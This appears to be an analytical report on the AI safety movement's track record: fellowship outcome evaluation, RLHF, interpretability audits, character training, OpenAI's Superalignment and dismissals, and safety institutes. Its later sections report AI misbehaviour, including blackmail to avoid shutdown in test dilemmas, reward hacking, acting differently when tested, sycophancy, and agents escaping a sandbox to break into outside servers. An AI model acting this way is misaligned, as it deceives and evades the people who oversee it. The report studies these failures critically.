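MATS (2024) surveyed everyone who had finished its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment (49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent researchers).

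A response rate of 46% means that about 85 people didn't reply. If none of them worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%. (MATS's newer figure of 80% may be more complete, but the announcement doesn't explain how MATS arrived at it.)

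Alumni also judged MATS's effect on their work in the survey, and 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could apply to almost any publication. Fewer gave more definite answers, with 10% saying that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months and 14% saying by one to six months.

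Thirty percent of alumni would also have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already committed and would probably have tried to enter the field anyway. It is less clear that they would have succeeded, because even a beginner who can afford to work unpaid needs an experienced researcher willing to supervise them.

The strongest claims concern new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, says in MATS's recruitment material that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Hobbhahn was already doing safety research on a grant, so MATS probably didn't bring him into the field. But if he is right, it helped create about 20 jobs in the field. A founder of Timaeus, another research group, told MATS, more cautiously, that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway,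 but more than a year later.

In late 2025 another 123 alumni answered a survey, though MATS (2026) warns that it was voluntary and attracted engaged and successful alumni. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Some of these benefits are worth more to the field than others. Someone who has become a better researcher will do better work in any job, but a stronger résumé may only help them beat another applicant. The field then gains only the difference between the two applicants' work, which could be very small.

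### Tracing people's careers

AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018, puts people into small teams that work part-time on a research project with a mentor. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* looked up what 101 participants in three online camps had done before and after the camps, instead of relying on whoever answered a survey.

Arb Research found 21 people who first published research on AI or AI safety after the camp. It excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 who had plausibly changed direction. In its survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal and another 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

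The camp redirected about 8% of people according to the career search and 17% according to the survey. With samples this small, the gap could be chance, but it could also arise if people the camp had redirected were more likely to reply. If none of the people who didn't reply had been redirected, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

Arb Research settled on 5% to 10%. The camp spends between $60,000 and $300,000 on about 100 participants, which gives the following costs:

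| Share of participants redirected | Cost per new researcher if the camp spends $60,000 | Cost if it spends $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | About $37,000 | About $187,000 |

For comparison, one fund was paying people about $53,000 a year each while they taught themselves AI safety. The camp is cheap by that standard if the 5% to 10% figure is right, but may not be if the 1.6% figure is. In either case, the new researchers' salaries are an additional cost.

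The camp commissioned this assessment, and Arb's directors had attended the camp. The assessment describes one of them as a typical researcher produced by the camp. However, the investigator worked independently and had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had really changed.

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, followed up on the 342 people it admitted to its 2022 alignment course. Only 18 of them were working on AI safety when they applied, but 123 were by early 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already said on their application forms that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot says it helped them get there faster. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. The course cost £440 per student, or at least £7,500 for each person redirected into the field.

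Twenty out of 342 is 6%, which is close to Arb's figure for the camp. This is mildly reassuring, since the application forms recorded people's plans before anyone knew the outcome. But ChatGPT came out between the course and the follow-up. Some of those 20 people could have become interested in AI safety in 2023 anyway, as many others did, and BlueDot had no comparison group to test this.

### Several programmes, one career

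80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has taught more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 have full-time jobs in AI safety. It assumes the courses made each of those employed 10% more likely to join the field, which it argues would be equivalent to almost 100 whole careers. If BlueDot had instead redirected people at its 2022 rate throughout, the total would be about 400, although later and larger classes may have been less committed.

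The figure of 1,000 is surprisingly high, because the whole field had only about 1,100 people in 2025. The field has grown since then, and BlueDot may define an AI safety job more broadly than the people who did the count. The programmes' claims also overlap, because someone who took a BlueDot course, attended AI Safety Camp and then got into MATS counts as a success for all three. A review of 647 alumni of nine fellowships found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, not counting those whose only other programme was an introductory course. Adding up the programmes' claims would therefore count many researchers two or three times.

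### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety checked what 17 training programmes had published about their results. The programmes included MATS, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp.

| What the programme had published | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a programme began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
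| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

Programmes that mentioned at all what would have happened without them had only asked participants about it. The auditor also noticed that the best-funded organisations tended to publish the least detail. BlueDot had raised $35 million and reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, was the only programme that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

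MATS's director replied that this pattern is itself a selection effect, since the camp commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Those investigations may be excellent, but outsiders can't check them, and a funder choosing between grants doesn't necessarily measure what would have happened without the grants.

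The auditor argued that a graduate who gets a job adds to the field only if the graduate would not have entered it anyway and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. Suppose a programme accurately reports 100 placements, and 30 of those graduates would otherwise have gone into another field. If equally good candidates would have filled half of those 30 jobs, the programme has added 15 researchers.

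This is a little too strict. The person who would have got the job may find another one in the field, and a graduate who starts an organisation creates jobs instead of filling one. Programmes also save employers time by identifying good candidates. But the auditor is right that alumni surveys can't show who else would have been hired. The only such evidence the auditor found came from 80,000 Hours, which had identified 15 cases where an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

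Someone who trained a junior researcher in 2019 probably had a better chance of adding one to the field than someone who trains one today. In 2018 AI Safety Camp reportedly accepted about 80% of applicants, so there can't have been many good candidates waiting for each place. In 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows, more than three times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 count, and only about 300 people for other kinds of work. Even now, a good junior researcher may be much better than the next applicant, and employers still complain that they can't find experienced managers, mentors and operations staff.

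### Comparing applicants just above and below the line

The auditor proposed a better method, called a *regression discontinuity design*. Many programmes score applicants and admit those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly the same, except that the first group got in. If the two groups' careers then differ sharply, the programme is probably the reason.

Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more, and a researcher looks up where the applicants are 18 months later:

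| Score | Admitted | Working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | No | 20% |
| 65–69 | No | 25% |
| 70–74 | Yes | 45% |
| 75–79 | Yes | 50% |

Stronger applicants are more likely to end up in the field whether or not they get in, and here the share who do rises by five percentage points with each step up the table. Without the programme, we would expect 30% of the 70–74 group to work in AI safety. In fact 45% do, so the programme added 15 points. It would have caused only about a third of their AI safety careers, even though it could truthfully advertise that nearly half of these participants work in the field.

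The researcher wouldn't need a survey, because most people's jobs and publications are public. Programmes already have past applicants' scores, though they would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis to use them.

The method works best when small differences in score mean very little, which seems to be true here. MATS found that application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the year. A coding test predicted who got in, but not how well they did in the programme.

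Comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off would not work well for MATS. Its numerical cut-off only decided who went forward to the mentors, and mentors almost never chose anyone near the bottom of that group, so applicants just above the cut-off had hardly any more chance of a place than those just below it. It would make more sense to compare the lowest-ranked people who received offers with the 63 or so on the waiting list.

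### Objections to the design

Most programmes are too small to be studied this way on their own. If the researcher in the example had only 30 people on each side of the line, a true difference of 15 points would come with a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 24 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researcher would need about 160 people on each side, and more to fit the trend in scores as well. MATS takes about 120 people at a time, and most other programmes take far fewer. The auditor therefore suggested combining data from several programmes, which would show whether they work on average but not which ones do.

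Some rejected applicants get into a similar programme, and some reapply the following year and succeed. Comparing accepted with rejected applicants would then show how much better one programme is than the alternatives. The difference could be near zero even if the programmes together had added most of the field's researchers.

A more basic objection is that a study of borderline applicants would miss the few people who may account for most of a programme's value, because they would have got in under almost any cut-off. In comments on its summer 2023 review, MATS called it plausible that the top one to five scholars were responsible for most of the impact. An organiser from another programme, ML4Good, said it mostly runs its courses for the best three of about fifteen participants.

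The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for getting a job, but Hobbhahn, who would have had a job in AI safety anyway, says he wouldn't have founded Apollo. It also isn't clear that programmes can tell in advance who will be outstanding. A senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior colleagues and found that the two who did best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". The ML4Good organiser, however, couldn't remember anyone from the bottom tenth of an intake ending up near the top.

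MATS's director has a different objection, that the programme mainly tries to speed up careers. It picks the strongest applicants, many of whom would have reached the field eventually. But if 100 people each start six months sooner, the field gains 50 years of work, as much as five extra people would do in ten years.

A study could measure whether programmes added researchers, but it would have to record when each person got their first job in the field and keep checking for several years to see who stayed. Suppose a fellow finds a job after 6 months and would otherwise have found one after 24. At 18 months the programme would seem to have added a researcher, but by three years it would seem to have made no difference.

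### Should programmes choose at random?

A lottery among good applicants would give the clearest answer, because chance alone would decide which of them got in. Someone with experience in global health proposed running one for a single intake, and called the lack of evaluation "borderline neglectful" for programmes that cost this much.

MATS's director argued against it. He thinks AGI is probably only a few years away, so every intake matters, and slightly worse fellows would waste the time of mentors, who are much scarcer than students. The mentors are also volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best would leave if MATS made them take other people. Finally, the results that matter most, such as new organisations and leading research jobs, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

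These are good reasons not to pick fellows at random from 2,200 applicants. They are much weaker objections to a lottery between two people whom a mentor likes equally, and they don't apply to looking up what happened to people MATS turned down in 2023, which wouldn't affect any current fellow or mentor. The director said he would like to see independent evaluation of AI safety projects, and would pay for it if he didn't have an obvious conflict of interest. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and said it would aim to add a comparison group next time.

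### Alumni who make AI more capable

Some graduates of these programmes end up doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. If a programme trained enough of them, it could backfire.

Few alumni work on capabilities, though estimates vary by source. In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents, or 1.4%, was working on capabilities. MATS disclosed that two more alumni had chosen that answer but replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and one of those two described the job as a mix of pretraining and alignment. The review of 647 alumni from nine fellowships estimated that about 4.5% worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. In a 2026 discussion, MATS's director said that, according to its career data, eight alumni have jobs in safety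 for every one in capabilities.

The estimate based on career data is much less favourable than the survey's ratio of 56 to 1. This may be partly because alumni have changed jobs since 2024, but people who went to work on capabilities may also have been less willing to tell MATS.

With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, the harm would cancel the benefit if one capabilities researcher did as much harm as eight safety researchers did good. In 2023, MATS estimated that one more typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, reasoning that safety had more easy progress left to make and that most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation. Its director has since said that 100 is probably closer. Even the 2023 estimate would have to be too high by a factor of at least 40 for the harm to cancel the benefit.

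But that calculation treats all the alumni as people the programme added. Let a be the share of alumni in safety who wouldn't otherwise have worked on it, and k the share of alumni in capabilities who wouldn't otherwise have worked on that. The harm cancels the benefit when one capabilities researcher does as much harm as this number of safety researchers do good:

8 × a / k

If MATS redirected the same share of its alumni in safety as of those in capabilities (a = k), the answer is still 8. The answer falls to 2.4 if MATS redirected 15% of those in safety and 50% of those in capabilities, and rises to 24 if the shares were 15% and 5%.

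MATS argues that k is low because its typical scholar is a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics who would probably have worked in AI anyway. That seems right, but MATS also says it recruits mainly from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, where people are already inclined to work on safety. This suggests that a is low too.

The exchange rate is also less certain than MATS's estimates imply. Those estimates are for typical capabilities researchers, and someone on a frontier company's pretraining team is not typical. Not everyone agrees that an extra safety researcher does much good, either. One participant in the 2026 discussion thought that most alignment research is useless, as most work in any field is, and that the movement helps mainly by getting people to understand what is happening with AI. Someone who holds that view and thinks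 frontier researchers greatly speed up AI could easily put the exchange rate above 8.

Most MATS graduates who work in capabilities would probably have had similar jobs without the programme, and the companies could have hired others. The programmes are therefore unlikely to have backfired through their ordinary graduates. An exceptional graduate could still make a programme backfire. If one fellow in a hundred can account for most of the good it does, one who makes a breakthrough in capabilities could account for most of the harm.

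## What came of the alignment teams inside AI companies?

Some people who worried early about AI joined alignment teams at the companies building it. Defenders of the movement count these teams among its main successes, because their methods end up in products that vast numbers of people use. Critics answer that the best known of those methods helped turn a research project into ChatGPT, and that the teams make reckless companies look responsible.

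### From the institutes to the companies

The first teams hired from the small circle around Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and its allies. Jan Leike spent six months at the institute before joining DeepMind in 2016. Victoria Krakovna, who had helped found the Future of Life Institute, joined DeepMind the same year. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, after a doctorate in learning theory. He eventually ran its language model alignment team and was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (Filan 2021).

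Leike took over Christiano's team in 2021, while Chris Olah and Amanda Askell left OpenAI for Anthropic. People from the same circle now decide how Anthropic's model should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. Joe Carlsmith came from Open Philanthropy, and the other named contributors include Olah, Karnofsky and several Claude models.

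### How RLHF works

The most influential product of these teams is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can often recognise a good answer without being able to write down a rule for producing one, and RLHF lets them train an AI system anyway. For a language model, it usually goes like this:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text. People write sample answers to some questions, and the model learns to imitate them.
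2. The model writes two answers to a new question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
3. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score that predicts which one people will pick.
4. The first model writes more answers and the reward model scores them. Training then adjusts the first model so that it earns higher scores, without anyone having to read each answer.

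If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, its predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being picked, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. When a person picks A, training raises r_A and lowers r_B, and the changes are larger if the reward model had predicted B.

The reward model only approximates human judgement. A model optimised too strongly for the reward model's scores will produce strange answers that score well but that nobody likes, so developers subtract a penalty for differing too much from the model they had after step 1.

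### A safety technique becomes a product

In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and two colleagues published the experiment that made RLHF look practical. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips. Another simulated robot, meant to grasp an object, learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

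Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, explains why he worked on RLHF even though he expected it to run into trouble. People find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and a capable AI might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He had ideas for addressing these problems, but most researchers thought even the simple version was impractical. He wanted to show that the simple version worked so people would become interested in fixing its problems. He considered starting with computer-generated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing.

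Getting the method to work on language models took longer. A prototype in mid-2017 was disappointing, and a larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished its first project only in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and some of the team began turning the method into a product. OpenAI released the result, InstructGPT, in early 2022. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's even when the InstructGPT model was more than 100 times smaller, and the extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method on conversations.

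### Did RLHF do more harm than good?

Christiano still thinks the work was worth doing, mainly because researchers can't properly study how a simple method fails until somebody has built it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, rely on the same techniques. He also thinks alignment researchers who avoided anything useful would never learn how to make their ideas work in practice.

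He thinks the harm was small, partly because imitating good answers, as in step 1, works nearly as well as RLHF, and partly because companies had more and more reason to develop RLHF themselves. He thinks making AI less useful in order to slow it down is like lobbying for a badly designed tax system so that voters will resent new taxes. In a footnote he added later, he "wildly" guesses that his work at OpenAI made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not one of the top ten, and that it brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

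Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT accounted for about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He added that Anthropic was the only other company focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system, and that many of the same people had founded it.

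Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and made for conversation, at a time when few people knew how good language models had become. He accepted the $10 billion but considered it a small share of all AI investment, so he guessed that the extra money brought AGI forward by only a week or two. Habryka expected a larger effect because he thought this money would go towards AGI more directly than most AI spending does.

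Christiano and Habryka mainly disagreed about whether a chatbot that only imitated good conversations would have caused the same excitement. OpenAI had sold a model trained by imitation before it released one trained with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which RLHF gave a real but modest improvement. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft launched on Bing in February 2023, which called itself Sydney and threatened some of its users. He thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was too erratic to sell, but he was relying on someone else's guess about Microsoft's methods.

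Better evidence came three months later, when Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a language model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RLHF (*LIMA*, 2023). People rated its answers as equal to or better than those of OpenAI's RLHF model 65% of the time. The two were built on different underlying models, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, it suggests that someone could have made a popular chatbot without RLHF, though it would probably have given answers that embarrassed its owner more often.

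If so, RLHF was responsible for only part of ChatGPT's effect. But Christiano's argument that others would have developed it anyway also weakens the case for the benefits. Suppose safety researchers brought RLHF forward by T months, and that having it a month sooner helped alignment research by an amount g and increased the danger from faster progress by an amount h. The net effect is

T × (g − h)

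If someone else would soon have invented RLHF, T is small. A small T shrinks both the benefit and the harm, but it can't turn a net harm into a net benefit. People who call RLHF inevitable when discussing ChatGPT but a breakthrough when discussing alignment are using two different values of T. One commenter made a similar point to Christiano, who replied that most research has its effect by getting something done sooner and in a different way.

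Whether g is larger than h depends on how much researchers learned from having RLHF early. They saw it fail in the ways they had predicted. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users and encouraged their delusions, and traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A company that had invented RLHF only to sell chatbots would have run into the same problem, perhaps with fewer employees who had expected it.

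### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a neural network to find out why it behaves as it does. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, separates the network's activity into many patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous bridge or an insincere compliment.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic tested whether such tools help catch a dishonest model. Researchers secretly trained a model to exploit reward models' mistakes. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models give those recipes higher scores. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

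In an online discussion of Matthews's article, a sceptic objected that finding a hidden aim by searching the training data doesn't count as detecting misalignment. This is partly right, since one of the three successful teams relied on the data and didn't use sparse autoencoders. The other two used them, so interpretability was helpful but not essential in this test. The test was also artificial, because the researchers had planted the flaw and knew there was something to find.

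Audits of real models have also produced findings. Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 and found internal patterns that represented suspicion that a situation was fake. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so some of its good results had depended on recognising that it was being tested. That dependence is hard to establish from a model's answers alone.

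Work towards the original goal of fully understanding a network has gone less well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months.

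One reason for Anthropic's change is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss something. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's team now helps investigate why they did so.

Companies would have done some of this work anyway. Customers dislike black boxes, engineers want to know why a model makes mistakes, and the US military started a research programme on explainable AI in the 2010s. But if customers were the main reason, we would expect similar efforts at every large AI company. A defender's rough count of citations to recent papers put Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI and far ahead of everyone else. This fits the view that safety-minded staff made the difference,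 though those two companies may simply have hired the best people in the subject.

Tools for finding ordinary faults in AI models would probably exist even without the safety movement. It is less likely that companies in 2021 would have paid people to look for hidden aims, years before any customer had a reason to worry about them.

### Teaching principles and character

Anthropic began training its models on written principles in 2022, and Askell's work on Claude's character grew out of the same idea. One sceptic in the discussion of Matthews's article wondered whether this had made much difference or had just put a "nice and brittle mask on the beast".

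Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide some of the best evidence on this. In 2025 Anthropic had found that AI models from several companies would sometimes do terrible things in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

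| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

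The last row is the most surprising, because in those conversations the AI only gives advice and doesn't face a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

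Training on dilemmas that closely resembled the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. This is a small, documented example of the false sense of security on Schmied's list.

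Anthropic has used the better methods in every model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on these tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that this makes the model safe. They ran most of their experiments on smaller or older models, and they can't rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they didn't test. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

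Seven months later Lindsey was less optimistic. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings could be correct, since a method can carry over from giving advice to resisting blackmail and still fail in the long, unsupervised jobs that newer models do. But Lindsey's remark is a reason not to treat a score of zero as proof that the problem is solved.

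Any company that sells a chatbot has to decide how the chatbot should behave, so some character training would have happened even without the safety movement. A company that thought only about sales might have chosen a more flattering character, and it would have had little reason to test whether its chatbot would blackmail an engineer.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Sutskever and Leike that was supposed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then have it do most of the work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date.

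Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk quickly. If that computing power had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three.

The team lasted about ten months. In its best-known experiment, it studied whether people could supervise a model more capable than themselves. The team used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to train GPT-4, which then performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model, but worse than it could have done with good supervision.

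Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to 20%.

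Work on the plan has continued since the team ended. Leike joined Anthropic, as did Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the GPT-2 experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models more than four times as large. But all ten failures already had public tests, so the agents could tell when they were succeeding, whereas Superalignment was meant to deal with failures that people can't recognise.

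### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI lost three more of its safety staff in the autumn of 2026, when it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July it had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Korbak was also METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

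OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of violations, but gave no details and did not connect the violations to METR or Hugging Face.

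Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove this access but it failed to, and that when she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details from anything he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three of them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

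Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were justified. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals frightened the rest of OpenAI's safety staff, which could be true even if OpenAI had a genuine complaint about confidentiality. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that has not happened so far. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. It is harder to find out whether employees have become more reluctant to raise concerns.

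### Do the teams make companies look safer than they are?

Critics call safety work that mainly improves a company's reputation "safety-washing". The AI Safety Camp organiser who called Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists accuses them of doing this at OpenAI. He thinks they built ever larger models that nobody understood while promoting interpretability as if it would soon catch up.

A team backfires in this way only if the trust it creates increases the danger more than its work reduces it. Superalignment is the clearest example of unearned trust, because OpenAI got credit in 2023 for a promise that it apparently didn't keep. But much of what the teams publish is unflattering, which is hard to explain if all of it is advertising. For example, Anthropic itself published the blackmail experiments. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment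 researcher there, called current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones.

There is good evidence that the teams have changed products. Anthropic's alignment team develops Claude's persona and the methods and data for training Claude, according to the team's official page, *Alignment*. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues led to changes in later models. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that the company was using simple detectors that read the internal activity of Gemini, its main model, to catch misuse.

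The evidence that alignment teams have changed companies' decisions is weaker. A better-behaved chatbot is also easier to sell, so a company's willingness to adopt such improvements doesn't show how it will act when safety is expensive. Anthropic did hold Claude back in 2022, but OpenAI apparently refused the Superalignment team its chips. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Korbak had been trying to find out why. In their letter, he and his colleagues urged the company not to go further in that direction, but by then they no longer worked there.

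Safety researchers who resign and explain why, as Leike did, can take back some of the credibility they lent the company, but only if they are free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after Vox reported on them, the same month the Superalignment team ended.

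## What did AI safety institutes and company safety frameworks change?

An alignment team can improve a company's models but can't overrule the chief executive. Since 2023, many safety advocates have tried to constrain AI companies from outside or get them to make commitments in advance. They helped set up government institutes that test models before release, and they persuaded companies to write frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on what a company will do if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities.

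An AI safety institute reduces the danger only if somebody acts differently because of its tests, and a company safety framework does so only if the company takes a precaution it would otherwise have skipped. Defenders of the movement count both as successes. Several governments now have an institute and most leading companies have a framework, but this shows only that the ideas spread.

### Britain starts testing models

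In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. The next month the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis at Downing Street. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls them telling him that the pace of AI progress surprised even them and had profound implications for jobs and national security.

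Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run the taskforce. Hogarth had just published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". He had also invested early in Anthropic, and he sold his stake after taking the job, so he missed a very large gain as the company's value rose sharply.

In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. People from the safety movement took several senior technical jobs. Geoffrey Irving, who had led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, became chief scientist. Jade Leung, who had helped found an AI governance research centre in Oxford before joining OpenAI, is now chief technology officer. Others came from universities and the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence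 agency.

By May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

### The American institute and two new names

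The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical standards. Paul Christiano, who co-invented RLHF, became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before release.

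In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias and freedom of speech to concentrate on crime, cyberattacks and weapons. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its officials now describe its work in terms of national security and competition with foreign AI developers, and present it as the industry's main point of contact in the government.

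The word "safety" disappeared from both names, but most of the work that safety advocates cared about survived. In 2025 the British institute built tests for early signs that a model could copy itself onto other computers. It also studied how to catch models that do badly on tests to hide what they can do. People who wanted government to examine bias in AI lost more from the changes than people who feared human extinction from AI.

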